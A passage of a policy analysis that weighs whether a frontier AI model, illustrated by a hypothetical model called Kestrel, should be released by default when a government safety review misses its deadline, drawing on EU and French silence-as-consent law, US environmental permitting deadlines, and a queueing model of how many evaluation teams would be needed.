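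Congress would also have to decide who may bring a challenge. Developers could usually show that an improper delay had cost them money, as the generators did with the PJM change. Someone who feared a biological attack might struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require, and Congress can't remove that requirement. Congress could instead let outsiders ask a separate government official to review the case.

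Any challenge would need to move much faster than the PJM case. A ruling in 2029 on a model released in 2027 would come too late to be useful. Even a five-day review after launch could be too late for an open-weight model. The rules could require the tester to give notice around day 25 if it expected to miss the deadline, so that a challenge could begin before release.

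## Silence as consent in EU services law and in France

The American rules on silence apply to particular permits, petitions and rates. In 2006 the European Union made deemed approval the default for permits across much of its service economy, and in 2013 France adopted it as a general principle for its whole administration. Both allowed exceptions, and France made many for safety, security and environmental permits, the decisions most similar to approving the release of a frontier model.

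### Article 13 of the Services Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, is meant to help businesses such as builders, hotels and consultants set up anywhere in the EU. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them write the national law to achieve it. Article 13 covers the permits a business needs before it can start work.

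Each authority must decide within a reasonable period that it has set and published in advance. The directive doesn't prescribe a number of days, so a city could set 30 days for one kind of permit and 90 for another. The period begins only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority must also acknowledge the application, state the period and, where the rule applies, explain that silence will count as approval.

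If a case is complex, the authority may extend the period once, for a limited time. It must justify the extension and notify the applicant before the first period ends. If a city has 60 days to decide on a permit for a climbing hall, for example, it can take another 20 days on day 55 if it explains why. By day 61 it is too late to extend, because the law already treats the permit as granted. European lawyers call this form of deemed approval tacit authorization.

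Member states may make "different arrangements" where overriding reasons of public interest justify them, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The directive's list of such reasons includes public security, public health and the protection of the environment. A country could therefore treat silence as refusal for a permit to handle explosives, or give silence no legal effect. The directive excludes several sensitive fields entirely, including healthcare, transport, financial services and private security, so they do not need the exception.

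Article 13 is in some tension with Article 9, which lets a country require a permit only when one is necessary, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late to be effective. If the authority then misses its deadline, it can only inspect afterwards. This may not matter much for a climbing hall, which an inspector can close the following week, but it would matter a great deal for an open-weight model, because released weights cannot be recalled.

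Germany and France have used the freedom in Article 13 in opposite ways. Section 42a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act provides for deemed approval, but only where another law specifically orders it, so silence counts as approval only for the types of permit a legislature has chosen. France made approval the default and then listed exceptions.

### The French reversal of 2013

For nearly 150 years French law treated an authority's silence as refusal. Lherbier (2021), in *Proposition de loi visant à mettre l'administration au service des usagers*, a report for the Senate's law committee, explains that this rule originally helped applicants. French administrative courts could review a decision but had no procedure for challenging the lack of one, so they invented a fictional refusal that a person could take to court. From 1864 an applicant had to wait four months before silence counted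 as refusal, and from 2000 two months.

In France, an authority's silence generally meant refusal until the law of November 12, 2013, which followed President François Hollande's call for a "simplification shock". If an authority doesn't answer a request within two months, the request is now approved unless an exception applies. The Services Directive was one inspiration, but the French rule covers far more than services, including university enrollment and fishing permits.

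The government added the rule by amendment while the bill was before Parliament. Deguergue's *Le silence … en droit administratif français* (2015) describes French legal scholars' criticism of it as unanimous. Ministers had always planned exceptions. When they presented the reform in September 2013, they named public health, defense and security as examples, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du 16 septembre 2013* (2013).

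The rule took effect for the central government on November 12, 2014 and for local authorities and social security bodies a year later. This gave officials time to go through thousands of procedures and decide what silence should mean in each. The government published a list of the procedures in which silence meant approval. But according to AP-HP's *Circulaire du 13 novembre 2014* (2014), the Paris public hospitals' summary of the official instructions, the list had no legal force of its own, so an applicant who relied on a mistaken entry could still lose.

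The standard period is two months, but the government can set a different one by decree if a procedure is urgent or complex. Silence counts as an answer after 15 days when an employer asks to exceed the maximum working time, and after 12 months when a person applies to join the list of court-appointed administrators.

The clock for approval starts when the right authority receives the request. If a company writes to the mayor instead of the prefect, who represents the state in each area, the two months begin only when the letter reaches the prefect. The clock for refusal starts when the first office receives the letter, even if it is the wrong one. A bill in 2021 would have started both clocks at the first office. Lherbier objected that some applicants would deliberately send their requests to the wrong office, hoping the time would run out before the right one saw them.

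Some people who commented on the ecology ministry's draft decrees also worried about when the clock would start. According to a summary on Vie publique, a government information site, they complained that applicants would be unsure of the date if the clock started with a "complete" file. One suggestion was to count from receipt of the last document instead.

### Proof of approval and the power to undo it

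An approval by silence leaves the applicant with no document to show a bank or a customer, so French law requires the authority that failed to answer to issue a certificate on request. A 2021 bill would have given the authority 15 days to do so, but the Senate committee did not adopt the bill.

For some decisions, the authority must also publish the original request so that neighbors and competitors learn of a possible approval in time to challenge it.

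The authority can generally withdraw an unlawful approval only within four months, the same limit that applies to a signed decision. After four months, the approval normally stands even if the law required the authority to refuse it, unless the applicant obtained it by fraud.

Under such a rule, the authority would receive the biological finding on Kestrel on April 7, a week after the deemed approval, and would have until the end of July to withdraw the approval. But it could do so only if the approval had been unlawful. For the finding to justify withdrawal, a statute would have to make dangerous capabilities a ground for refusal. If researchers discovered in September that Kestrel could help build a weapon, the deadline would have passed, and the authority would need a separate power, such as one to suspend dangerous models.

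A certificate for an AI model should also state that the model was approved because the review deadline passed. Otherwise, a customer could easily take "approved on March 31" to mean that somebody had tested Kestrel and found it acceptable.

### More exceptions than cases

In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, examined 43 draft decrees that kept 1,843 procedures as exceptions under the old rule that silence meant refusal. It told the authorities to concentrate on putting the new principle of silence as consent into effect, however many exceptions there were.

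Senators Portelli and Sueur (2015) reviewed the reform's first results in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*. They counted about 3,600 central government procedures to which the new principle was supposed to apply. Silence meant approval in 1,200 of them, or a third, up from 400 before the reform, and still meant refusal in the other 2,400. In 470 of the 1,200, the applicant had to wait longer than two months.

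Later counts are more favorable to the reform. A 2019 government report counted 1,148 procedures in which silence meant approval, or 38 percent of the total. For his doctoral thesis, the public law scholar Armand Desprairies removed duplicates and procedures that had been abolished, and included those of local authorities and social security bodies. He found that silence meant approval in 1,377 of 3,009 procedures, or 46 percent. Lherbier reproduces his figures for the remaining 1,632, in which silence meant refusal.

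| Why silence still meant refusal | Procedures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties and EU law, constitutional rights, national security or public order | 672 | Permits to own weapons |
| General exclusions, such as money claims and staff matters | 185 | Claims for compensation |
| The nature of the decision, or "good administration" | 718 | Registration of a boat |
| A separate law with its own rule | 57 | Some changes to the conditions of an environmental permit |

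These figures count types of procedure, so a permit that thousands of people request every year counts the same as one that nobody has requested since 2014. The figures can't show how many approvals came from silence, or how many of those were mistakes.

Portelli and Sueur judged the results for central government broadly positive. They thought the rule encouraged faster answers, because officials had to reply in time to avoid approving something unwise or even illegal. This is plausible, but they gave no figures on response times before and after the reform, and officials can also meet the deadline by refusing.

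Lherbier accepted six years later that the reform had met its aim of increasing the number of approval procedures, but she thought it had made the law unreadable in the process. The 2015 review illustrates the problem with the rules parents face in the education system. Silence meant approval after two months for a request to change schools, and after three months for a request for a school outside the family's area. It meant refusal after two months for a place in the preparatory classes for elite colleges, and after eight months for a room in student housing.

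French judges have also disagreed about whether silence meant approval. A large dairy farm in northern France, known as the farm of a thousand cows, claimed that the authorities' silence had given it permission to combine herds. The administrative court in Amiens agreed that the approval rule applied, but the appeal court in Douai and then, in September 2021, the Conseil d'État held that silence had meant refusal.

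An AI statute would avoid most of this confusion because it would have one procedure and could state one rule. But similar confusion could arise if Congress added separate rules for open-weight models, small updates and releases to trusted partners, particularly if a developer couldn't tell in advance which rule applied to its model.

### Why safety, security and environmental permits stayed outside

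France's ecology ministry exempted more procedures than it opened to deemed approval. It identified over 500 decisions within the reform's scope, according to its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 69489*. Silence meant approval for 194 of them. The ministry exempted 233 because tacit approval would conflict with the constitution or treaties, and 40 because of the nature of the decision or for good administration. About 50 more already had an express rule that silence meant refusal, which the ministry kept.

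Most of the ecology ministry's exceptions are based on conflicts with higher law, which is consistent with the large amount of EU legislation on pollution, waste and water.

The French constitution also limits when silence can count as consent. In a 1995 ruling on security cameras, the Constitutional Council held that the law could not allow silence to authorize their installation. According to Portelli and Sueur, the underlying reason is that some decisions put individual liberty at risk. A camera affects everyone who walks past it, but those people have no part in the correspondence between the applicant and the prefect.

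Lherbier makes a similar argument about permits in general. Only the applicant and the authority are parties to the file, but permits are usually required to protect somebody else, such as a neighbor or the public. When a letter goes missing, an applicant who should have been refused gets the permit, and the neighbor bears the consequences. This also treats applicants unequally, since another person with an identical file may have been promptly and correctly refused.

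Her other objection is that treating silence as consent only works for yes-or-no decisions. It works for a building permit if the official merely checks whether the plans comply with the rules. It doesn't work when the official must choose among several candidates or decide how much compensation to pay. Of the 718 discretionary exceptions Desprairies counted, 183 involved competing requests.

Treating silence as approval could settle whether Kestrel may be released, but it can't set conditions on the release. A useful review often does, for example by requiring the developer to first repair a safeguard or limit access to biological tools. A deemed approval would give the developer the broadest permission it had asked for, which is roughly what happened with Verizon's petition in 2006.

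The French exceptions also treat first approvals differently from renewals. If a company applies to open a site for scrapping old vehicles and the authority is silent for 18 months, the application is refused. If an existing operator applies to renew its approval, silence means the renewal is granted. A medicine's marketing authorization can also be renewed by silence. The authority has already examined these sites and products at least once, so they have had some review even if it misses the renewal deadline. A new frontier model is much closer to a first application than to a renewal.

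Few of the French exceptions exist because offices are overloaded. Desprairies found 14 procedures that the government had exempted because too many requests would prevent proper checks, and 15 because of a high risk of fraud. Most of the others depended on what was being decided rather than on the office's workload. That is sensible for a legislator, because workloads change from year to year while the harm from a wrongly approved weapon permit stays the same. But it also means that the exceptions offer little protection when an office handling an ordinary procedure loses half its staff.

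Senator Dany Wattebled, who proposed the 2021 bill, thought the government had too much freedom to make exceptions, and wanted to remove its power to exempt procedures by decree on grounds of their nature or good administration. Lherbier admitted that these grounds were vague, but replied that Parliament would have two years to write hundreds of justified exceptions into law, and that forgetting one could create a right to something that can't be provided through silence. Legislators writing a frontier AI statute have an easier task, since they can debate one exception openly instead of leaving it to a decree.

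### Commission v Belgium

Belgium had already run into the conflict with EU law that French officials wanted to avoid. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Justice considered permit rules in Flanders and Wallonia, the country's two largest regions. A company first applied to a lower authority, whose silence counted as refusal. The company could then appeal to a higher authority. If that authority was also silent, the permit was deemed granted, so a company could get a permit without either authority making a decision.

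The European Commission, which enforces EU law, argued that this breached five environmental directives. Four of them, on waste, groundwater, industrial air pollution and dangerous substances in water, required a permit before the activity began. The fifth required an assessment of a project's environmental effects before the authority gave consent.

The Flemish government had argued before the case reached court that tacit permits were rare and limited in scope. It also said that officials knew the consequences of missing a deadline and examined every request thoroughly, including those they did not answer. If that was true, the tacit permits differed from ordinary ones only in lacking a written decision.

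The Court ruled against Belgium without examining how careful the officials had been. It relied on earlier cases, including one on groundwater that required an express authorization or prohibition based on the results of each investigation. Another held that the main aim of the fifth directive was to have significant projects assessed before consent. The Court concluded from these cases that national authorities had to examine every request individually, and that tacit authorization was incompatible with that duty.

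The reasoning is strongest for groundwater, where the law demands an express decision. Silence would break that rule even after an excellent investigation, and so would a deemed refusal. For the other directives, a duty to examine every request does not strictly rule out approval by silence, since an authority could in principle examine a file and then say nothing. But the duty would be hard to enforce, because the permit would look the same to an outsider whether or not the authority had examined the file.

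Belgium also didn't dispute the breach in court and only pointed to new legislation that the two regions were preparing. The ruling is therefore clear on the law but contains no evidence about how the tacit permits worked in practice, such as how many there were or whether any caused pollution.

Compliance took time, and in July 2003 the Commission sent Belgium a formal opinion urging it to comply fully (Agence Europe, 2003). Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, said of the authorities' duty that "it is not enough to be passive", according to *Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*.

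The ruling would not bind Congress. Unlike the Belgian regions, which were subject to EU law, Congress can put a duty to test and a right to release the model when the review window expires in the same statute. But the statute would still contradict itself if its stated purpose were to ensure that no covered model reached the public untested, because every default release would defeat that purpose. OpenAI's blueprint is more consistent because it treats the evaluation as advice that the developer must wait for, up to a limit.

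### Tacit approval in the EU AI Act

The EU has nevertheless put deemed approval into its main law on artificial intelligence. Article 60 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers companies that want to test certain high-risk AI systems on real people before putting the systems on the market. High-risk systems include software for selecting job applicants, marking exams or assessing credit. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the article's current wording may differ.

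The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the law treats both the test and the plan as approved. But in a country whose law doesn't provide for tacit approval, the company has to wait for authorization.

Article 60 combines silent approval with other protections. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and may be extended once by up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. The authority can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections. The company must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

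Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on Kestrel and wants to try it on 500 job applicants who have agreed to take part. The authority is short of staff and does not respond within 30 days, so the test begins. A week later an inspector finds that the tool marks down older applicants. The harm is limited because the authority can halt the test, and the company knows which 500 people were affected, so human recruiters can look at their applications again.

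The approval also covers only the trial. Before selling the recruitment tool, the company must still meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems.

Releasing Kestrel to the public would differ from an Article 60 trial because millions of people could use the model within days, most of those it might harm would never have consented, and nobody could reverse an attack it had helped someone carry out. Article 60 is therefore a reasonable precedent for letting silence approve a small, supervised trial, such as giving Kestrel to a dozen banks under agreed controls while the biological tests continue, but it gives very little support for approving a public release that way.

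## Deadlines without automatic approval: US environmental review

US environmental review is the main example of a deadline that has consequences but doesn't lead to deemed approval. A federal agency that takes too long to review a pipeline or power line may have to explain the delay publicly or defend it in court, but the company still doesn't get a permit.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, including permits for private projects, before they decide. Agencies can skip the study for routine actions under a categorical exclusion. If they don't expect significant effects, or can't tell whether there will be any, they write a fairly short environmental assessment. Significant effects require a full environmental impact statement. About one percent of NEPA analyses are full statements, according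 to the White House's *New data shows Biden-Harris administration improved speed of federal permitting* (2025).

NEPA separates the environmental study from the decision to permit a project. An agency can approve a project even if its impact statement describes serious damage, and an excellent statement doesn't oblige it to approve. CAISI's evaluations are also separate from any power over a release, so in this way NEPA's deadlines are a closer match for AI testing than a merger authority's deadlines.

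### Timetables and reasons under FAST-41

A large infrastructure project may need permits from half a dozen agencies, any of which can hold it up. Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015, known as FAST-41, created a council to coordinate these agencies, with an executive director whom the president appoints. FAST-41 mainly covers projects likely to cost more than $200 million, and developers choose whether to apply.

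Under the U.S. Code's *Permitting process improvement* section, the executive director has 14 days after a developer's notice to post the project on the Permitting Dashboard, a public website. Within another 60 days, the lead agency must consult the developer and the other agencies and set a timetable with intermediate and final dates for every federal review and permit. The lead agency may consider the project's complexity and each agency's resources, so an understaffed office can ask for a later date at the start instead of missing an unrealistic one.

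The Permitting Council's *2022 Data Management Guide* (2024) describes these timetables as flexible, but to change one, an agency must consult the executive director and the developer, get the agreement of the other agencies affected, and justify the change in writing. The executive director must also approve on the record any change that moves a final date by more than 30 days. Nobody may change a date during the 30 days before it falls due, so an agency can't move a deadline it is about to miss.

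Extensions may total no more than half the original timetable, so a two-year timetable can be extended by up to one year. Delays outside the control of any government, such as a developer's failure to supply data, don't count toward that limit. The White House budget office can allow more time, but it must tell Congress within five days why the earlier timetable failed.

An agency that misses a date, or expects to, must publish its specific reasons on the dashboard and propose a new date. It then posts a status report every month until it finishes. These posts make the delay public, but the developer does not gain the right to build if the agency is still late.

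### The 2023 limits and the right to a schedule

FAST-41 sets a separate timetable for each project. In June 2023 Congress added general limits to NEPA itself, of one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement. The U.S. Code starts the count at the earliest of three events:

- the agency decides that NEPA requires the document
- the agency tells the applicant that its application for a right-of-way is complete
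- the agency publishes a notice of intent to prepare the document

All three depend on the agency. An agency that wants more than two years can delay its notice and do some of the work beforehand, much as the European Commission does in its talks with merging companies.

Congress also limited the length of the documents. An assessment may have 75 pages and a full statement 150, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. Citations and appendices don't count, so an agency can meet the limit by moving material into appendices. Before the limits, full statements averaged over 600 pages, not counting appendices.

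A lead agency that can't finish on time may set a new deadline in consultation with the applicant. The extension may last only as long as the agency needs to complete the document, but the law doesn't require the applicant's consent or limit the number of extensions.

An applicant can also ask a court to find that the agency missed its deadline. If the court agrees, the court must set a schedule of no more than 90 days for the agency to act, unless the agency needs longer to comply with other laws. A wind farm's developer might go to court in June over a statement due in May, win in September and receive the statement in December. The agency could still refuse the permit. If the agency had instead extended the deadline in April, the developer would have had to argue about whether the extra time was necessary.

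Each lead agency must report its missed deadlines to Congress every year, naming the responsible office, explaining the failure and giving an expected completion date. Although the text could be clearer, an agency that misses its original deadline must report the delay even if it extended the deadline, because the reporting duty would otherwise be easy to avoid.

### Whether the deadlines made reviews faster

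Full statements have become faster, but most of the measured improvement came too early for the 2023 limits to explain it.

The main figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) measures the time from the notice of intent to the record of decision, in which the agency announces what it will do. The headline figure in its later report, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), stops at the final environmental impact statement, before the decision.

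| Full statements | End of the count | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Record of decision | Average of about 4.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | Final statement | Median of 2.4 years |
| 2024 only | Final statement | Median of 2.2 years |

The figures in the table measure different things, so they do not show that reviews now take half as long. The first figure runs to a later event, and it is an average, which a few ten-year reviews can raise considerably. The median is the middle case, so extreme delays barely affect it.

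The council's own like-for-like comparison shows a smaller drop, with the 2024 median 28 percent below 2020's and 20 percent below 2010's. That implies medians of about 3.1 years in 2020 and 2.8 in 2010. Reviews therefore slowed over the 2010s, and then the median fell by roughly ten months between 2020 and 2024.

A typical statement completed in mid-2024 began in the spring of 2022, over a year before Congress passed the limits. A statement that began on the day the limits became law wouldn't have been due until June 2025. The figures also stop in 2024, so they include only the quicker reviews among those that started under the new law. The council expected the median to fall further as more of the completed statements benefited from recent reforms.

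Earlier deadlines may have helped. A 2020 regulation had set limits of one and two years, though a senior official could waive them. But agencies also received more money and staff for permitting in these years, and the types of project changed. If agencies move easier projects to short assessments, the full statements that remain will be harder and the median may rise, even if the agencies are working faster. Fewer very large projects would lower the median. The medians also leave out projects that developers abandoned and reviews still under way.

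Even in 2024, agencies finished only about 41 percent of full environmental impact statements within two years. The outgoing Biden administration published these figures in its last week as evidence of its success, so it had no reason to understate how many were finished on time.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors strong regulation, reviewed earlier research and found that studies consistently put the median time for a full statement between two and four years. It also found that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Companies may instead be waiting for financing, state permits or a grid connection. If that is right, many projects could finish only slightly sooner even if agencies met every NEPA deadline.

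### The paid track and the Seven County ruling

In July 2025 Congress allowed developers to pay for shorter deadlines. A developer that pays 125 percent of the expected cost of the review receives an assessment within 180 days or a full statement within a year, about half the ordinary limits. If the developer prepares the document itself, it pays 125 percent of the cost of supervising the work instead. The agency can still refuse the project in either case.

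An AI tester could charge a similar fee, and the extra 25 percent might pay for more evaluators if the tester could keep the money. But hiring takes months, and until the new evaluators started, speeding up the review of a developer that paid might mean taking evaluators away from one that hadn't.

In lawsuits, opponents of a project often argue that the agency overlooked something, so an agency that fears losing has a reason to study every conceivable effect, whatever the deadline. The Supreme Court reduced this legal pressure in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It was the Court's first case in two decades on the scope of NEPA reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

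The case concerned a railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. Opponents said the agency should have studied the additional drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Court held that the agency didn't have to, and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of their reviews.

The deference in the ruling makes it harder for an opponent to show that an agency did too little, so an agency with two months left can now drop a marginal study with less fear that a court will cancel the permit. The ruling does not make careless reviews acceptable, however, and the railway's statement, at over 3,600 pages, was not rushed. A court would probably defer at least as much to government experts on which tests a frontier model needs. An AI statute should therefore list the minimum tests rather than rely on judges to catch an inadequate evaluation.

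### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress had been working on a larger overhaul for years. The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025). Senate committee leaders from both parties then negotiated the main permitting bill of 2026, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and introduced it that September. It passed the Senate by 62 to 33 in November and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1 (Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026)). Trump signed it into law two days later.

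The Act keeps NEPA's limits of one and two years and adds deadlines for the permit decisions that follow. Under the Senate bill, according to the Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), agencies that took part in the review have 90 days to decide on the remaining permits, and other agencies have 120. Without these deadlines, an agency could finish its review on time and then leave the permit undecided.

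The bill also dealt with late starts. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026), the September version gave an agency 60 days to say whether an application was complete and another 60 to decide what level of review it needed. These deadlines would make it much harder for an agency to hide months of work before the official start.

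The October text set unusual penalties for officials when a review missed its deadline, according to a critical memo by the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (Bookbinder, 2026). Senior career staff responsible for the late review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing it. The head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had finished. Bookbinder doubted that these penalties were constitutional. They would also take senior staff away from other reviews, which could then become late too.

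His larger objection was that the bill made courts almost irrelevant. If a judge finds a NEPA review inadequate, the agency must correct it, but the permit stays in force and the company can keep building. He argued that this gives agencies "a huge incentive" to put minimal effort into their reviews. He conceded that the change is smaller than it looks, because judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits that an agency would probably issue again.

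Other provisions restrict an agency's power to revoke or change an issued permit. In November, seventeen state attorneys general raised legal concerns about these and other provisions. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, called their questions hard but expected the bill to speed up clean energy and cut carbon emissions.

An AI law could reasonably adopt the deadlines without the rest of the package. A rushed review would do far more harm if the law also made every release permanent.

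### The Clean Water Act and the yearly refiling

Under one American environmental rule, an authority that misses its deadline does lose its right to decide. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act requires a project that needs a federal license and may discharge into a state's waters to also get a certification from that state. The state can grant the certification, refuse it or attach conditions, but it waives that right if it doesn't act within a reasonable time, which can't exceed one year after it receives the request.

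A waiver removes one reviewer and any conditions that reviewer would have imposed, but it isn't a deemed approval of the project, because the federal agency can still refuse the license. The lost conditions can be important. The National Law Review's *Washington Court Requires Explicit Leakage Monitoring in CWA § 401 Certification* (2026) describes a September 2026 ruling on a hydroelectric storage project near the Columbia River. The court largely upheld the state's certification but set it aside on one point because it didn't explicitly require monitoring for leaks. If the state had missed its one-year deadline, it would have had no certification in which to require monitoring.

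States that needed more than a year asked applicants to withdraw their requests and resubmit them, which appeared to restart the one-year limit. Applicants often agreed because the state could otherwise deny the request. American merger rules allow a similar maneuver but give companies only one free refiling, a limit Section 401 did not have.

The power company PacifiCorp took this furthest with its dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its federal license expired in 2006, but the dams kept running on annual extensions. Under an agreement with the two states about the dams' future, the company withdrew and resubmitted the same certification request each year in a single letter. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and wasn't part of the agreement, argued that the states had long since lost their right to decide.

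In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit agreed, holding that the states and the company could not restart the year by exchanging the same request, because the limit would then have no effect. Projects outside the Klamath were delayed too. Of the 43 license applications then before the federal energy regulator, 27 were waiting for a state certification, and four of those had been pending for more than ten years.

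The ruling left some room for refiling. It didn't decide how different a new request must be to start a new one-year period. In 2021 and 2022, two other appeals courts found no waiver where the evidence didn't show that the state had coordinated the withdrawals. A state can also refuse a request before the year ends and invite the applicant to reapply, which meets the deadline with a formal decision but doesn't speed up the review.

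Section 401 shows how a strict time limit can lead the reviewer and the applicant to cooperate in getting around it. The state wanted to keep its power, the company wanted to avoid a refusal, and the people harmed by the delay had no part in the arrangement. Kestrel's developer could face the same choice if an authority with a veto asked it on March 29 to withdraw the model and resubmit it on March 31. An AI statute could prevent this by providing that resubmitting an unchanged model never starts a new window, and by instead letting the reviewer extend the existing window if it gives reasons.

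### Timetables and court orders for a review that lasts weeks

FAST-41's periods are far too long for model testing, but its rules could work on a smaller scale. When Kestrel's window opened on March 1, the tester would publish three dates, perhaps March 12 for the cyber tests, March 20 for the safeguards and March 30 for the biological tests. By March 20 the tester would know that the biological tests were running late, and it would have to say so then, give the reason and propose April 9 as the new date. An official outside the testing team could have two days to accept or reject that date.

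FAST-41's cap of half the original timetable would allow up to 15 extra days, until April 14. Kestrel's testers need only ten, so the alarming result of April 7 would arrive before release. The developer would learn of the delay eleven days before its planned launch instead of on the day itself. Monthly status reports would be too infrequent for so short a review, but the tester could report twice a week.

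This only protects the public if the law also forbids release until the review ends, which the present voluntary order doesn't do.

A fully public dashboard would cause problems for AI testing that it doesn't cause for pipeline projects. Competitors would learn that a new model existed and roughly when it would launch. A notice that the biological tests needed more time might also alarm customers, even if the delay was only due to a broken server. The tester could instead share the full timetable with the developer and a congressional committee during the review, then publish it after the model's release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The public would then at least learn how long reviews take and who caused the delays.

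Court enforcement is harder to adapt. NEPA's 90-day schedule is three times as long as Kestrel's entire window, and a judge would rarely hear the case before the ten extra days had passed. The right to go to court would matter more if the tester used up its extension and still gave no end date. A judge could then order it to finish within, say, 15 days. The judge wouldn't know how long a biological test should take, but the tester would have to defend its estimate with evidence, which would be hard if it were merely stalling.

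Developers could still fairly complain that going to court takes too long. A pipeline may operate for 40 years, so three months in court is a small part of its useful life. A frontier model can lose its lead to a competitor in that time, and a court order to finish the tests wouldn't restore the lead.

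## What a deadline does when the evaluator is overloaded

Kestrel's review ran late because its tests took 40 days. A review can also run late because nobody is free to start it. If every team is busy until March 16, half of Kestrel's 30-day window passes before testing begins.

### How many teams five developers would need

A simple queueing model can estimate how often this would happen. The model here makes five assumptions:

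- Five developers each submit a covered model every 49 days on average.
- Submissions arrive at random, and one developer's timing doesn't affect another's.
- One team tests one model at a time, and an evaluation takes 30 days on average.
- Evaluation times follow an exponential distribution, in which most evaluations finish sooner than average and a few take far longer.
- Teams take models in order of arrival and finish every evaluation they start.

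The 49-day figure is the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases in early 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023, according to an unnamed tracker cited by R&D World (2026). The queueing model needs an average, which can be longer than the median. If gaps between releases were as random as the model assumes, a median of 49 days would mean an average of 71, and about a third less work for the evaluator. In a personal blog post, *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 23 flagship releases from seven laboratories in the first half of 2026, or one per laboratory every 55 days, which suggests an average between the two. Using 49 days as the average therefore slightly overstates the evaluator's workload.

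The workload is the number of evaluations that would be under way at any time if no model had to wait. Five developers times 30 days, divided by 49 days, gives about 3.06.

Three teams could complete 36.5 evaluations a year, but about 37.2 models would arrive. The average shortfall is less than one model a year, but the teams would have no spare time to recover from a bad month, so the backlog would grow without limit in the long run.

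With four or more teams the backlog stays finite, and a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges gives the share of models that have to wait. Call the workload *a* and the number of teams *c*:

share that waits = B ÷ (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. A covers the cases where at least one team is free, and B covers those where all are busy. For four teams, A is 13.5 and B is 15.6, so 54 percent of models wait. The term c/(c − a) becomes very large when the workload is close to the number of teams, so waits rise steeply for a tester with little spare capacity.

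The share that waits longer than *t* days is the first result times e^(−(c − a)t/30), where e is about 2.718. With four teams and 15 days, that is 0.54 times 0.63, or about a third.

| Teams | Time each team is busy | Models that wait | Models that wait over 15 days | Models unfinished 30 days after submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All of it | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly all, eventually |
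| 4 | 77% | 54% | 33% | 57% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% | 10% | 43% |
| 6 | 51% | 11% | 2 to 3% | 39% |

Six teams would almost eliminate the waiting but would be idle about half the time. They could use that time to build new tests or examine models already on the market, though a budget committee might see the idle time as waste.

Adding teams does much less to reduce the share of evaluations that miss the 30-day window, shown in the last column. Even with unlimited staff, 37 percent would take more than 30 days, because the average evaluation itself takes 30 days. Even if no evaluation had to wait, the average would have to fall to about ten days for 95 percent to finish on time. Congress should therefore set a window much longer than the average evaluation, or evaluations will routinely miss the deadline.

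Results in practice might be better than these, because the exponential assumption means that some evaluations take three months and others only a day or two. If every evaluation took exactly 30 days, the average wait would be roughly half as long.

The result depends even more on which models the rule covers. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, found that large improvements in the best available model came about every three and a half months. If only the models that made those improvements needed a full evaluation, a single team would be idle most of the time.

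### Clustered releases

The formula also assumes that developers don't react to each other, which is too optimistic. Suppose every evaluation takes exactly 30 days and the tester has four teams. If the five developers submit at even intervals, a model arrives every 9.8 days and none has to wait. If all five submit on March 1, four start at once and the fifth waits until March 31. Its 30-day window closes before anyone looks at it, even though the tester has the same staff and the same number of models to test over the year.

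Model releases do bunch together. According to R&D World, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released new open-weight models within about three weeks in April 2026, and that month OpenAI also announced a life-sciences model that it restricted over biosecurity concerns. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* lists 17 releases in June 2026 and 59 in September. It includes small models from many providers, most of which no review rule would cover, so it is weak evidence of how many frontier models arrive together.

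Testers could reduce clustering by letting developers book a start date. A company usually knows weeks ahead roughly when a model will be ready, and it might prefer a guaranteed team on March 10 to a place in the queue on March 1. Testers would need to penalize cancellations in some way, or developers would reserve dates they didn't need.

### What happens to the unfinished work

Under default release, the queue can't grow forever because models leave it when their review windows expire. Overload therefore causes untested releases instead of delays. This explains the objection that OpenAI's expiry rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest.

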